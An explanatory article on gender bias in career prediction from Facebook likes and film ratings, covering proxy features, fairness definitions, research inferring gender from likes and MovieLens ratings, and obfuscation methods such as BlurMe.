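# Gender bias in career prediction from Facebook likes and film ratings

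## How online behaviour can carry gender into a career prediction

Gender bias in career prediction is a systematic difference between the jobs or fields of study that a computer system predicts for women and for men, beyond what individual aims or abilities would explain. These systems use records of online behaviour, chiefly the Facebook pages a person has liked and the films they have rated. The bias can appear even when the system is not given anyone's gender, because women and men differ on average in the pages and films they choose and in the work they do. A program that searches for links between tastes and occupations will therefore pick up any part of those links that is due to gender.

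Interest in such systems comes partly from career counselling. In *Debiasing Career Recommendations with Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, Islam, Keya and colleagues (2021) imagined a tool that would use social media data to advise young people on college majors, certificates and jobs to apply for. They thought recommenders could reinforce the gender disparity in fields such as computer science, or possibly help reduce it.

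### From likes to a suggested career

A behavioural trace is a record of something a person did online, such as liking a page, rating a film or writing a post. A single trace carries little information, so systems collect many of them in a user–item matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each page or film. Each cell is 1 if the person liked or rated the item and 0 otherwise. The invented matrix below covers five people and four pages, and its last column shows the field of study that the system has to predict.

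| | Barbie | Yoga studio | Space museum | Football club | Field of study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nursing |
| Bea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Nursing |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Computer science |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Computer science |
| Fay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? |

Collaborative filtering recommends to a person what people with similar online behaviour chose. Online shops use it to suggest products. *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a career recommender as suggesting similar college majors to people who share similar interests. The simplest version counts shared likes. Fay shares two with Bea, one with Anna, one with Carl and none with Dev, so she gets Bea's field, nursing. Without the Barbie column, Bea and Carl would tie at one shared like each, and Carl's field, computer science, would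 be as good a suggestion as nursing. The matrix has no column for gender, but Fay's recommendation still depends on a page that mostly girls and women like. Islam and colleagues use the same page as an example, noting that people who like it may be more likely to be female and less likely to study computer science.

Real matrices are far larger and emptier. The Facebook matrix that Islam and colleagues used has 29,081 people, 42,169 pages and about 5.4 million likes. Each person likes roughly 185 pages on average, so 99.56% of the cells are 0. A 0 is ambiguous, since the person may dislike the page or may never have come across it. Two people with very similar tastes can easily have no page in common, so counting shared likes works poorly.

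Most systems therefore compress the matrix into embeddings. An embedding is a short list of numbers, learned from the traces, that represents a person or an item. Matrix factorisation, a standard way to learn embeddings, starts with arbitrary numbers for every person and every page. It scores a person and a page by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding the products, with a correction for how popular the page is and how readily the person likes pages. It adjusts the numbers over many passes until pairs with a like tend to score high and pairs without one tend to score low. Suppose Bea's list has become (0.9, 0.8), the Barbie page's (1.0, 0.1) and the football club's (−0.7, 0.3). Ignoring the corrections, Bea scores 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.98 with Barbie and −0.39 with the football club.

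Nobody decides in advance what the numbers in an embedding should represent. If gender helps predict who likes a page, numbers that track gender will reduce the program's errors, so training will tend to produce them. Wang and colleagues did not use gender to train their embeddings, but they still needed a separate step to remove information about it afterwards.

### Inferring gender, predicting a job and recommending one

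The same matrix can be used to infer a person's gender, predict their current occupation, or recommend an occupation to take up. These tasks are easy to confuse, but good performance at one is weak evidence of good performance at the others.

Researchers can check a prediction of someone's gender against what the person entered in a profile. The accuracy of such predictions shows how much a person's likes and film ratings reveal about their gender, but it does not show that a career prediction system uses that information. The immediate concern is privacy, because people who have never stated their gender may have revealed it through their online behaviour.

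Researchers can also check a predicted occupation against the person's recorded one. Some difference between the predictions for women and men is correct. If most nurses are women, an accurate predictor will name nursing more often for women. The difference becomes suspect when it is larger than the real difference in their occupations, or when someone uses the predictions to decide who sees a job advertisement.

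No dataset records which career would have suited each person best, so researchers use the person's actual occupation or major instead and count how often it appears among a career recommender's first few suggestions. This is a reasonable check that the system has learned something, but it treats the present division of jobs as the correct one. If a woman would have enjoyed engineering but her teachers steered her into nursing, this method counts engineering as a wrong suggestion for her.

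### How women and men are spread over occupations and fields

The division that such systems learn from is large. In the annual tables that open with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, employment in 2025 averaged 163.5 million people, of whom 86.6 million were men, so women made up about 47%. Their share of particular occupations ranged from almost none to almost all. (The 2025 averages omit October, when a government shutdown stopped data collection, so they are not strictly comparable with other years.)

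| Occupation, United States, 2025 | Employed (thousands) | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool and kindergarten teachers | 644 | 97.1 |
| Registered nurses | 3,528 | 87.3 |
| Elementary and middle school teachers | 3,511 | 79.2 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,766 | 59.1 |
| Lawyers | 1,146 | 42.9 |
| Software developers | 2,254 | 20.3 |
| Mechanical engineers | 419 | 11.2 |
| Electricians | 1,063 | 3.5 |
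| Car mechanics and service technicians | 901 | 1.8 |

Broad job categories hide some of the gender differences between occupations. Women held 27.5% of computer and mathematical jobs overall, but 44.0% of jobs as computer systems analysts and 8.0% of those as network architects. For career prediction, the chance that a woman or a man holds a given job is more useful than women's share of that job. Employed women were nearly eight times as likely as employed men to be registered nurses (about 4.0% against 0.5%).

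The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM) traced these proportions in US occupations over fifty years and found that they shifted a great deal in some occupations as women entered the workforce, but barely changed in others. A system trained on old records will therefore be more out of date for some careers than for others.

Fields of study show a similar pattern. According to the OECD's 2025 chapter *Gender gaps in educational attainment and outcomes remain*, women in tertiary education are more likely to enrol in education, health and welfare, while men are more likely to enrol in information and communication technologies and in engineering, manufacturing and construction. Türkiye is an exception, as women make up around half of the graduates in each of the five fields that the OECD compared. In Islam and colleagues' Facebook data, women were 62% of the people who listed a college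 major but only 27% of those who listed computer science.

The OECD finds that the careers 15-year-olds expect to enter closely match the jobs that women and men now hold, though the pattern has shifted somewhat. On average across 25 EU countries, girls made up 44% of the students who expected to become science or engineering professionals in 2022, up from 35% in 2015. Women made up 32% of the people working in those professions in 2022. The gap is wider in computing. *Leading the Future*, a digest of OECD findings for girls' schools, reports that under 1% of 15-year-old girls aspire to a career in the field, compared with 8% of boys.

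### Interests, and other explanations of the division

Psychologists measure vocational interests with inventories, questionnaires that ask how much a person would like various activities or jobs. The usual starting point for comparing men's and women's interests is *Men and things, women and people* (Su, Rounds and Armstrong, 2009), a meta-analysis of the technical manuals for 47 inventories, covering 503,188 respondents. It reports differences as *d*, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. On a scale from working with things to working with people, men were nearer the things end by *d* = 0.93, a large difference for psychology. Men also scored higher on interest in engineering (1.11), science (0.36) and mathematics (0.34), while women scored higher on social (0.68) and artistic (0.35) interests.

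A *d* of 0.93 still leaves a lot of overlap. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen woman will be nearer the things end than a randomly chosen man about 26% of the time. The gap looks much bigger at the extremes. With the engineering figure of 1.11 and the same assumption, fewer than 1% of women reach the cutoff for the most interested tenth of men. So if only very interested people enter a field, a moderate difference in averages can go with a very lopsided workforce.

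The size of the difference, however, depends on the questionnaire. Su and colleagues found average effects ranging from 0.08 to 0.79 across inventories, and that some ways of developing the questions substantially reduce the difference between the sexes. A published commentary, *Interests, Gender, and Science*, calls "things versus people" an inaccurate and misleading name for the scale, arguing that some subscales mix items too varied for a single label. This objection doesn't remove the measured gap, but it makes it less clear which interests the gap reflects.

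Later work has mostly extended the 2009 result. *All STEM fields are not created equal* (2015) pooled 52 samples from 33 inventories to examine whether interests could explain why women are now overrepresented in the social sciences but remain a small fraction of engineers. Hedrih (2022), in *Women like working with people, men like working with things*, describes a study that found the people–things difference in responses from 42 countries. Women in that study also had somewhat stronger preferences for working with ideas and for prestigious jobs. In The Daily Illini's *Gender differences study shows gaps in occupational interests* (2018), James Rounds, a co-author of the 2009 meta-analysis, said the differences shrink in later adolescence. He attributed this to young men becoming more interested in people as they form relationships, perhaps start families, and have to work alongside others.

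In *People vs. Things*, Stewart-Williams argues that interests explain a great deal of the division of jobs between men and women. He draws on research by Kuhn and Wolter, who found that more people-oriented occupations tend to have more women. They also found that boys and girls leaned in the expected directions at ages 13 to 15, before entering apprenticeships. Stewart-Williams infers that employers' discrimination and other external barriers cannot fully explain the division. That seems right, but it does little to explain where the interests come from. The OECD cites evidence that children hold gender stereotypes about interest in technical fields by the age of six, and it attributes different career expectations largely to norms that children absorb from parents, teachers, toys and films. Such beliefs can also sustain themselves, because a field stays full of boys if girls avoid it for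 seeming to be for boys.

Differences in confidence may also help explain why women and men choose different careers. Wang and colleagues summarise a theory in which people's belief in their own ability has the strongest influence on what they pursue, and women have less confidence in mathematics because they have had fewer chances to learn it and fewer role models. In research that the OECD reviews, high-school boys rate their mathematical ability higher than girls rate theirs, even after allowing for test scores. The same OECD chapter also raises the possibility that some girls who are excellent at mathematics are even better at reading and choose their field accordingly.

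Discrimination can also affect who enters an occupation. Islam and colleagues cite a study which found that XING, a job platform similar to LinkedIn, ranked less qualified men above more qualified women. They also cite an older finding that a London medical school's screening of applicants was heavily biased against women and ethnic minorities. Men can face discrimination too, in occupations that employ mostly women. The OECD mentions recent research suggesting that men who apply for entry-level teaching posts may face bias. Pay and working hours also matter, since flexible arrangements make teaching attractive to working mothers and relative wages make it less attractive to men.

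These explanations can all be partly true, and they interact. They matter for career recommendation because the effect of a stereotyped suggestion depends on why a person avoids a field. A recommender that seldom suggests engineering to women does little harm if they prefer other work, but it adds to the discouragement if people have discouraged them from it. Islam and colleagues accept that different recommendations for women and men may partly reflect legitimate differences in preference, but they also point to stereotypes and a lack of role models. Likes and ratings are not enough to tell preference from discouragement, because a person who never had an interest and a person who gave one up may leave identical records.

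### A page that predicts nursing through gender alone

A proxy is a feature that predicts something wholly or partly because it is correlated with another attribute, here gender. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men like a certain page, and 10% of the women and 1% of the men study nursing. Within each gender, people who like the page study nursing exactly as often as people who don't.

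| | Like the page | Nursing students among them | Do not like it | Nursing students among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 600 | 60 | 400 | 40 |
| Men | 100 | 1 | 900 | 9 |
| All | 700 | 61 (8.7%) | 1,300 | 49 (3.8%) |

A system given only the bottom row will rate people who like the page as more than twice as likely to study nursing. That is accurate for the 2,000 people, but the whole difference comes from gender. Of the 700 who like the page, 85.7% are women, and 0.857 × 10% + 0.143 × 1% gives the 8.7%. Of the 1,300 who do not, 30.8% are women, and the same calculation gives 3.8%. In effect, the system roughly estimates each person's gender from the like and applies the matching nursing rate. Only someone with the gender column can discover this, by comparing likers with non-likers within each gender.

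Leaving out the gender column therefore does not remove information about gender from the data. Wang and colleagues list "fairness through unawareness" among the common definitions of fairness. Under this definition, an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use attributes such as gender. The system in the example meets this definition, yet its average predicted chance of nursing is 6.7% for women and 4.3% for men.

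That gap, about 2.5 percentage points, is smaller than the real one of 9 points because a single page is a poor indicator of gender. Adding a second page with the same pattern of likes, unrelated to the first within each gender, would move the averages to 7.5% and 3.5%. With dozens of such pages, they would approach 10% and 1%, which the system would have predicted if it had been given everyone's gender. Real pages are seldom such pure proxies for gender. A page of revision notes for nursing exams would presumably attract nursing students of both genders, so a like for it would still help predict who becomes a nurse among women alone or men alone.

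A recommender has to turn the predicted probability into a decision, and the gap then depends on where the designer sets the cut-off. The table compares the results at three cut-offs with the data and the average predictions.

| | Women | Men | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actually study nursing | 10% | 1% | 9 | 10 |
| Average predicted chance | 6.7% | 4.3% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Get the suggestion, cut-off at 3% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
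| Get the suggestion, cut-off at 5% | 60% | 10% | 50 | 6 |
| Get the suggestion, cut-off at 9% | 0% | 0% | 0 | – |

With the cut-off at 5%, everyone who likes the page gets the suggestion and nobody else does, so a 2.5-point gap in the predictions becomes a 50-point gap in who sees the suggestion. A list limited to each person's few most likely careers has the same effect, because a small difference in probability can decide whether a career makes the list.

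A system amplifies bias when the gender gap in its output is larger than the gap in its training data. Whether the 5% rule does this depends on how the gap is measured, so a claim of bias amplification needs to specify the measure. The gap grows from 9 percentage points in the training data to 50 in the suggestions, but it shrinks as a ratio, because women are ten times as likely as men to study nursing and only six times as likely to get the suggestion.

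Demographic parity requires that each career be recommended equally often to women and to men. The 3% cut-off satisfies it by suggesting nursing to everybody, and the 9% cut-off by suggesting it to nobody, but neither gives useful advice. A perfect predictor would suggest nursing only to the 110 people who study it, which would violate parity because 100 of them are women. Where women and men now differ in their careers, a system cannot both match people's current careers exactly and satisfy parity. Choosing parity means deciding that the current division of careers between women and men is a poor guide to which careers people should hear about.

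The system also makes errors about individuals that these group figures don't show. It gives a man who likes the page an 8.7% chance of studying nursing, although only 1% of such men study it. It gives a woman who does not like the page a 3.8% chance, although 10% of such women study it. Each prediction depends on how typical the person's tastes are of women. The 5% rule would have suggested nursing to 60 of the 100 women who in fact study it, but to only 1 of the 10 men. A good adviser would want to find the other nine men, since they chose nursing, but the rule misses them because their tastes in pages are ordinary for men.

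The example has two genders because the data include only two. Wang and colleagues built their recommender using data from 16,619 Facebook users, of whom 60% were female, 40% were male and none were non-binary. Islam and colleagues state that their fairness calculation assumes a gender binary. A system trained on such data will still predict a career for a non-binary person, based on the women and men whose tastes that person's likes resemble. Nobody can use these datasets to measure how good or how stereotyped that prediction is.

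## Facebook likes and the inference of gender

A career predictor can pick up gender from likes only if the likes contain information about it. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, tested this on 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had taken personality questionnaires through the Facebook app myPersonality and agreed to share their profiles and likes. The researchers tried to predict about twenty attributes from the likes alone, including gender, age, ethnicity, political views, personality and intelligence.

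### From 55,814 likes to one probability

The volunteers' user–item matrix contained about 10 million likes across 55,814 items. Volunteers had a mean of 170 likes but a median of 68, because a minority of very active users raised the mean.

The researchers compressed the matrix with singular-value decomposition (SVD), a linear algebra technique that rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, starting with the one that accounts for most of it. Each pattern, or component, has a weight for every page. A person's score on a component is, apart from scaling, the sum of the weights of the pages they liked. If the weights are 0.3 for a cosmetics page, 0.2 for a television drama and −0.25 for a video game, someone who likes only the first two scores 0.5. Pages that the same people tend to like get similar weights, so two people can have similar scores without liking any of the same pages.

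Keeping only the first 100 components gave each volunteer an embedding of 100 numbers. Gender comes in only at the next step, logistic regression, which learns how much each component should count:

P(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀))

C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the person's component scores. The program sets α and the β's so that the probabilities fit the genders on the volunteers' profiles as closely as possible. A sum of 0 in the inner brackets gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 1.5 gives 82%. For numeric attributes such as age, the researchers used linear regression, in which the sum itself is the prediction.

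A model can appear accurate only because it has memorised its training data. Kosinski and colleagues guarded against this with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the volunteers into ten parts, fitted the regression on nine and predicted the tenth, then repeated this until they had predicted every part.

### What an AUC of 0.93 means

The model predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93. This means that in 93% of pairs of one woman and one man, it gave the woman the higher probability of being female. The researchers describe this as classifying men and women correctly in 93% of cases, which is easy to misread because classifying one person alone is harder than comparing two.

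Suppose a model gives three women the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three men 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The woman scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a woman and a man, so the AUC is 0.89. Classifying individuals also requires a cut-off. At 0.5 the model misclassifies one woman and one man, an accuracy of 67%. At 0.35 it misclassifies only one man, and accuracy rises to 83% although the scores and the AUC have not changed. AUC and accuracy also differ in real results. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 70% for one set of predictions about whether phrases describe typically male or female actions.

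If women's and men's scores form bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would correctly classify roughly 86% of the Facebook users in this sample. Calling everyone a woman would be correct for 62%, the share of women in the sample. The cut-off would misclassify about one woman in ten and one man in five, because minimising total errors favours the larger group. The signal is therefore strong, but a system that relied on it would still get many people's gender wrong.

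Likes revealed other attributes less well, with the exception of ethnic origin.

| Attribute | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | AUC | 0.95 |
| Gender | AUC | 0.93 |
| Sexual orientation (men) | AUC | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | AUC | 0.85 |
| Whether parents separated before the person was 21 | AUC | 0.60 |
| Age | correlation | 0.75 |
| Openness | correlation | 0.43 |
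| Extraversion | correlation | 0.40 |
| Intelligence | correlation | 0.39 |
| Satisfaction with life | correlation | 0.17 |

AUC and correlation are on different scales, but under the same bell-curve assumption, the AUC for gender corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. This is close to the figure for age and well above those for openness and intelligence. The correlation of 0.43 for openness means that the predictions account for about 18% of the variation in openness scores. Part of the remaining variation comes from the questionnaire, which had only 20 questions for five traits. When people took it twice, their two openness scores correlated at just 0.50, so Kosinski and colleagues conclude that likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test itself.

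A career adviser would presumably want to know about a person's curiosity and abilities, but likes reveal these much less clearly than they reveal gender. The researchers did not measure vocational interests, though, and likes may well reveal those more directly.

### How many likes it takes, and which ones

To see how accuracy depends on the amount of data, the researchers took 500 users with at least 300 likes each and predicted their attributes from random subsets of 1 to 300 likes. Even a single like gave better predictions than guessing. Each further like helped, but by less and less.

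The invented page from the nursing example, which 60% of women and 10% of men like, shows why. Knowing only whether each person likes that page gives an AUC of 0.75, counting ties as half. Adding a second page with the same pattern, independent of the first within each gender, raises the AUC to about 0.86, and a third raises it to 0.91. Real pages seldom differ this much between genders, so it takes more of them to reach the same AUC.

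Most of the pages that help predict an attribute have no obvious connection to it. Kosinski and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the users they labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. Their model relied instead on popular pages that are each only weakly informative, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Some links have no apparent explanation, such as the one between liking "Curly Fries" and high intelligence, which that page was among the best at predicting. The same reasoning applies to gender, so a woman who removes the few pages that seem to reveal her gender still leaves dozens of others that each shift the estimate slightly.

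Hiding likes works better if a program picks which ones to hide. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) rebuilt the SVD model with 164,883 myPersonality users. They assumed an advertiser would target the tenth of users who scored highest for "female", then removed each user's most influential likes until that user dropped out of the top tenth. This took about 10 likes on average, and the typical user had around 200. With a different model, naive Bayes, it took about 320, because naive Bayes treats every like as separate evidence and so counts the same underlying taste many times. A company could therefore make hiding much harder by changing its model.

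Dropping out of the top tenth of scores also does little to hide a user's gender. In a sample that is 62% women, a user just below that cutoff is still almost certainly a woman, and the drop would barely affect the output of a career predictor that uses the full range of scores.

The protection from hiding likes also fades as users like more pages. In *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) set aside half of each user's likes, hid the likes that put someone in the top 5% for "male", and gradually added the other half back. After 10% more likes, 57.6% of these users were still outside the top group. Once their likes had doubled, only 21.5% were. Hiding whole groups of related pages, including any that the person liked later, kept 86.6% out. The likes carried no dates, so the simulation doesn't account for changes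 in people's tastes. Hiding groups also made personality predictions slightly worse, most of all when gender was the hidden attribute. Information about gender seems to be spread so widely through likes that removing it also removes other information.

### How far the result reaches

The 2013 sample was large but unusual. Its members had chosen to take a personality test on Facebook and donate their data, and their average age was under 26. The surplus of women affects accuracy for individuals but does not in itself inflate the AUC, which compares one woman with one man regardless of how many of each are in the sample. It is unclear whether tastes differ more or less by gender among such volunteers than among other users.

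The likes also date from 2012 or earlier. Some of the pages were jokes or declarations, such as "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps", and people may use likes differently now. The later studies don't settle this. Goethals and colleagues obtained a higher AUC for gender, 0.952, but they also used myPersonality data and left out users with fewer than ten likes. Their result confirms that the method works on myPersonality users but doesn't show that it works as well on other people.

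Independent tests on likes are scarce. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies that inferred personal attributes from online data. Of these, 241 inferred gender, often with accuracies of 80% or more, but most used written text and only three used Facebook likes. Hinds and Joinson also object that most of this research treats gender as binary, which ignores the different ways people express it.

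Kosinski and colleagues showed that likes contain a great deal of information about gender, but the main gap for career prediction is that they did not predict occupation. Stillwell later co-authored *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019), which predicted a related outcome, income, from likes and status updates.

### What became of the data

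Stillwell and Kosinski (2015) recount in *myPersonality Project website*, updated in 2018, that Stillwell made the myPersonality app in 2007 to share a questionnaire with his 50 Facebook friends. Six million people took a test before the app closed in 2012, and about 40% of them donated their Facebook data. The researchers shared anonymised data with other academics, who published more than 100 papers, but stopped in April 2018, citing the work involved. That month they also learned that a professor had left login details for the data in a public file on GitHub.

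In 2018, a scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used Facebook data without people's explicit consent. Stillwell and Kosinski state that the firm never had access to their data and that they turned down a request to use it for the firm. Facebook nevertheless banned myPersonality that August. According to the BBC's *Facebook bans second Cambridge psychometric quiz app*, Facebook objected that the app's developers had shared data with "limited protections" and refused an audit, and it planned to notify four million people. Stillwell called the decision odd, since Facebook had long known about the research.

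Stillwell and Kosinski report that page likes were always public until soon after their 2013 paper, when Facebook made them private by default. This protects people from strangers who might collect their likes, but not from Facebook. It also means that outside researchers need new volunteers or the company's help to repeat the study with current likes.

### Gender in playlists, advertisements and searches

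Recent studies have mostly turned to other behavioural traces, with mixed results. In *From Beats to Breaches*, Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026) used the public Spotify playlists of 739 people to infer gender. Standard classifiers scored around 0.45, compared with 0.27 for random guessing, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This signal is weak, though the classifiers had few people to learn from. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports inferring gender with 65% accuracy for music and 76% for films, using only the items that a recommender suggested to each person.

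The advertisements Facebook shows people can also reveal their gender. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, gave a language model descriptions of 435,000 advertisements shown to 891 Australians. The model inferred attributes including gender, age and education about as well as human judges did. It needed no training on people whose attributes were known, unlike the 2013 method, which needed thousands of such people.

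Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, also used a language model without special training, and compared the chatbot conversations of 212 people in India with their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing. Google searches gave the best result for gender, a weighted F1 of 0.90. F1 combines the share of a group's members that a model identifies with the share of those identifications that are correct, and the weighted version counts each group by its size. Since 174 of the 212 people were men, the score mostly reflects how well the model identified men.

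| Trace | Weighted F1 | Women recognised | Men recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google searches | 0.90 | 61% | 97% |
| YouTube searches | 0.89 | 58% | 97% |
| YouTube viewing | 0.86 | 47% | 96% |

The model identified gender correctly for about 91% of these people using Google searches, compared with the 82% it would have got right by labeling everyone a man. The group included only 38 women, so the percentages for women are imprecise, but the model clearly misclassified many of them as men, between two-fifths and half.

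The model's errors followed stereotypes. It treated searches for skincare, bridal wear and recipes as signs of a woman, and searches for technical documentation, engineering entrance exams and cricket as signs of a man. It misclassified women who looked up motorcycles, whiskey or technical certifications, and men who looked up romantic Bollywood songs or crafts. Because some of these searches relate to careers, the model is more likely to misclassify a woman preparing for a technical job as a man. A check for gender bias that relied on these guesses would therefore miss some of the women it is most important to count.

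## Film ratings and attempts to hide gender in them

Film ratings also reveal gender, though less clearly than Facebook likes do. In *BlurMe*, Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) inferred people's gender from their ratings alone, then added invented ratings to each person's record to disguise it. If the disguise worked, a career predictor might be able to learn from the altered records without picking up gender.

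The main test data come from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. The MovieLens 1M dataset contains about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, on a scale of one to five stars. It also lists each person's occupation, which makes it useful for career prediction.

### How accurate the inference is

Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) repeated the BlurMe experiments in *BlUrM(or)e*, using their own code because they did not have the original. The table compares the AUCs for four standard classifiers.

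| Classifier | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, Bernoulli version | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Naive Bayes, multinomial version | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.81 |

In the original study, logistic regression classified 80.2% of people correctly. That is only 8.5 percentage points better than calling everyone a man, which would be right 71.7% of the time because 4,331 of the 6,040 people are men. The reproduction reached 76%, or 81% after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The precision and recall that Strucks and colleagues report imply that their model correctly classified about 83% of the men but only about 60% of the women.

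The AUCs show a real signal because the share of men does not affect them. In *Towards user-oriented privacy for recommender system data*, Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson (2021) later tuned the logistic regression and obtained an AUC of 0.87 on the same dataset, still below the 0.93 that Kosinski and colleagues found for likes.

### Which films people rate, and the scores they give

A rating shows both that someone chose to rate a film and what they thought of it. The master's thesis *Protecting Implicit Sensitive Information from Inference Attacks* (Strucks, 2019) separated the two by replacing every score with a 1. The AUC for predicting gender stayed at 0.81, so the scores added nothing beyond which films a person had rated, and in this respect ratings work much like Facebook likes.

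The scores carry some information about gender, but the choice of films already reveals most of it. In *Recommending with an Agenda*, Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013) built a classifier that uses only the scores and ignores which films a person rated. Its AUC was 0.827 on MovieLens and 0.650 on Flixster, another film site. Logistic regression, which uses both the scores and the choice of films, reached 0.865 and 0.861. The choice of films looks like the more dependable signal, although the two classifiers also differ in other ways.

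Strucks also measured how much of the data the inference needs.

| What the classifier is given | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 random rating per person | 0.54 |
| Up to 5 random ratings | 0.61 |
| Up to 20 random ratings | 0.69 |
| Up to 100 random ratings | 0.78 |
| All ratings | 0.81 |
| Only the 76 films whose average ratings differed significantly by gender | 0.80 |
| 3,211 other films, without those 76 | 0.79 |
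| Only the number of films rated in each genre | 0.80 |

The 76 films are nearly enough to infer a person's gender, but it can also be inferred without them. As with likes, deleting the most predictive films would do little to hide a person's gender. Even the number of films a person rated in each genre is enough to infer it, because men rated relatively more action and science fiction films and women relatively more dramas and musicals.

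### Learning gender from well-chosen questions

Recommendation services often ask new users to rate a few films. Bhagat and colleagues showed how a service could choose those films to find out a user's gender while appearing only to learn their tastes. Their model extends matrix factorisation:

rating = u · v + z + random variation

Here u is the person's embedding, v is the film's embedding, and z adjusts for how women or men rate that film. The service learns v and z from users who have stated their gender. For a new user, it calculates the probability of their ratings if they were a woman and if they were a man, allowing for all the tastes they might have, and picks the more likely gender.

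The simplest strategy is to ask first about the films with the largest gap between the two adjustments. Suppose individual ratings of a film have a standard deviation of one star. One answer then gives an AUC of about 0.76 if women rate the film one star higher than men on average, but only about 0.56 if the gap is 0.2 stars.

A more elaborate strategy is to choose each film based on the person's earlier answers. For each remaining film, the program estimates how likely each possible rating is and the chance of getting the person's gender wrong after receiving it. It requests a rating for the film with the lowest expected chance of error, updates its estimate of the person's gender, and repeats until the chance of error is low enough.

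With 20 films chosen this way, the classifier came reasonably close to methods that used people's full histories. On MovieLens, the simple strategy did about as well as the adaptive one. Neither strategy made the recommendations noticeably worse than asking about random films, so users would have little reason to suspect anything. However, this was a simulation in which the program could ask only about films the person had rated. A real service would sometimes ask about films the person had not seen, although learning that someone has not seen a film may also be informative.

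A career site could do the same with an opening quiz about tastes, so people who reveal only a few tastes would be less protected than expected from the figures for random ratings.

### Adding films typical of the other gender

BlurMe's disguise has four steps:

1. Train a logistic regression on people whose gender is known, which gives every film a weight.
2. Make one list of films that point towards women and another of films that point towards men, with the strongest first.
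3. Add films from the other gender's list to each person's record until it is 1%, 5% or 10% longer. At 10%, a man with 100 ratings gets 10 extra films from the women's list.
4. Give each added film a plausible score, such as its average rating.

Weinsberg and colleagues compared three ways of choosing films in step 3. In the random strategy, every film on the list has an equal chance of being chosen. In the sampled strategy, films with larger weights are more likely to be chosen, and in the greedy strategy, the available film with the largest weight is always chosen. Strucks and colleagues report the original results for a logistic regression trained on unaltered records.

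| Accuracy of gender inference | No change | 1% added | 5% added | 10% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 77.6% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Sampled | 80.2% | 75.2% | 58.6% | 35.5% |
| Greedy | 80.2% | 57.7% | 17.3% | 2.5% |

The greedy strategy is effective because it uses the classifier's own weights to choose which ratings to add, but the size of the effect can depend on how the attacker prepares the data. In the reproduction, the 10% greedy disguise lowered accuracy only from 81% to 70% when the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Strucks could not explain this. Slokom and colleagues also normalised the ratings, but in their tests BlurMe still lowered the AUC to 0.22.

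Adding ratings to disguise gender did not seem to harm recommendations. In the reproduction, the typical error in predicted ratings (the root mean squared error) fell from 0.877 to 0.839 stars. This improvement calls for caution because the added ratings are mostly film averages, which are easy to predict. Slokom and colleagues warn that altering the data before setting some aside for testing can make the results impossible to compare. They kept the test ratings unaltered and, using a different measure of error, found a smaller improvement, from 0.753 to 0.748 stars with 5% added.

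### Reversing the signal does not hide it

A classifier that is right 2.5% of the time still reveals gender, because anyone who knows that BlurMe has altered the data can reverse each answer and be right 97.5% of the time. Hiding gender would mean bringing the AUC to 0.5, where the classifier's scores do not help distinguish women from men.

Strucks and colleagues found that a simple bar chart of ratings per film reveals the alteration. The greedy strategy keeps adding ratings for the same few films, so *Persuasion*, which had few ratings, ended up with about ten times as many. An attacker who spots such a spike could reverse the classifier's predictions or try to delete the added ratings. Slokom and colleagues note that the original BlurMe tests altered only 10% of the data at a time, which would have made the spikes less obvious.

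BlurM(or)e, the repaired version, stops adding a film once its number of ratings has doubled and moves to the next film on the list. It then deletes random ratings from people who have at least 200, to keep the total about the same. With 10% more ratings added, it lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 76% to 19%, compared with 2% for the reproduced BlurMe. Strucks estimates that adding about 2% would bring accuracy to around 50%, which would come closer to actually hiding gender.

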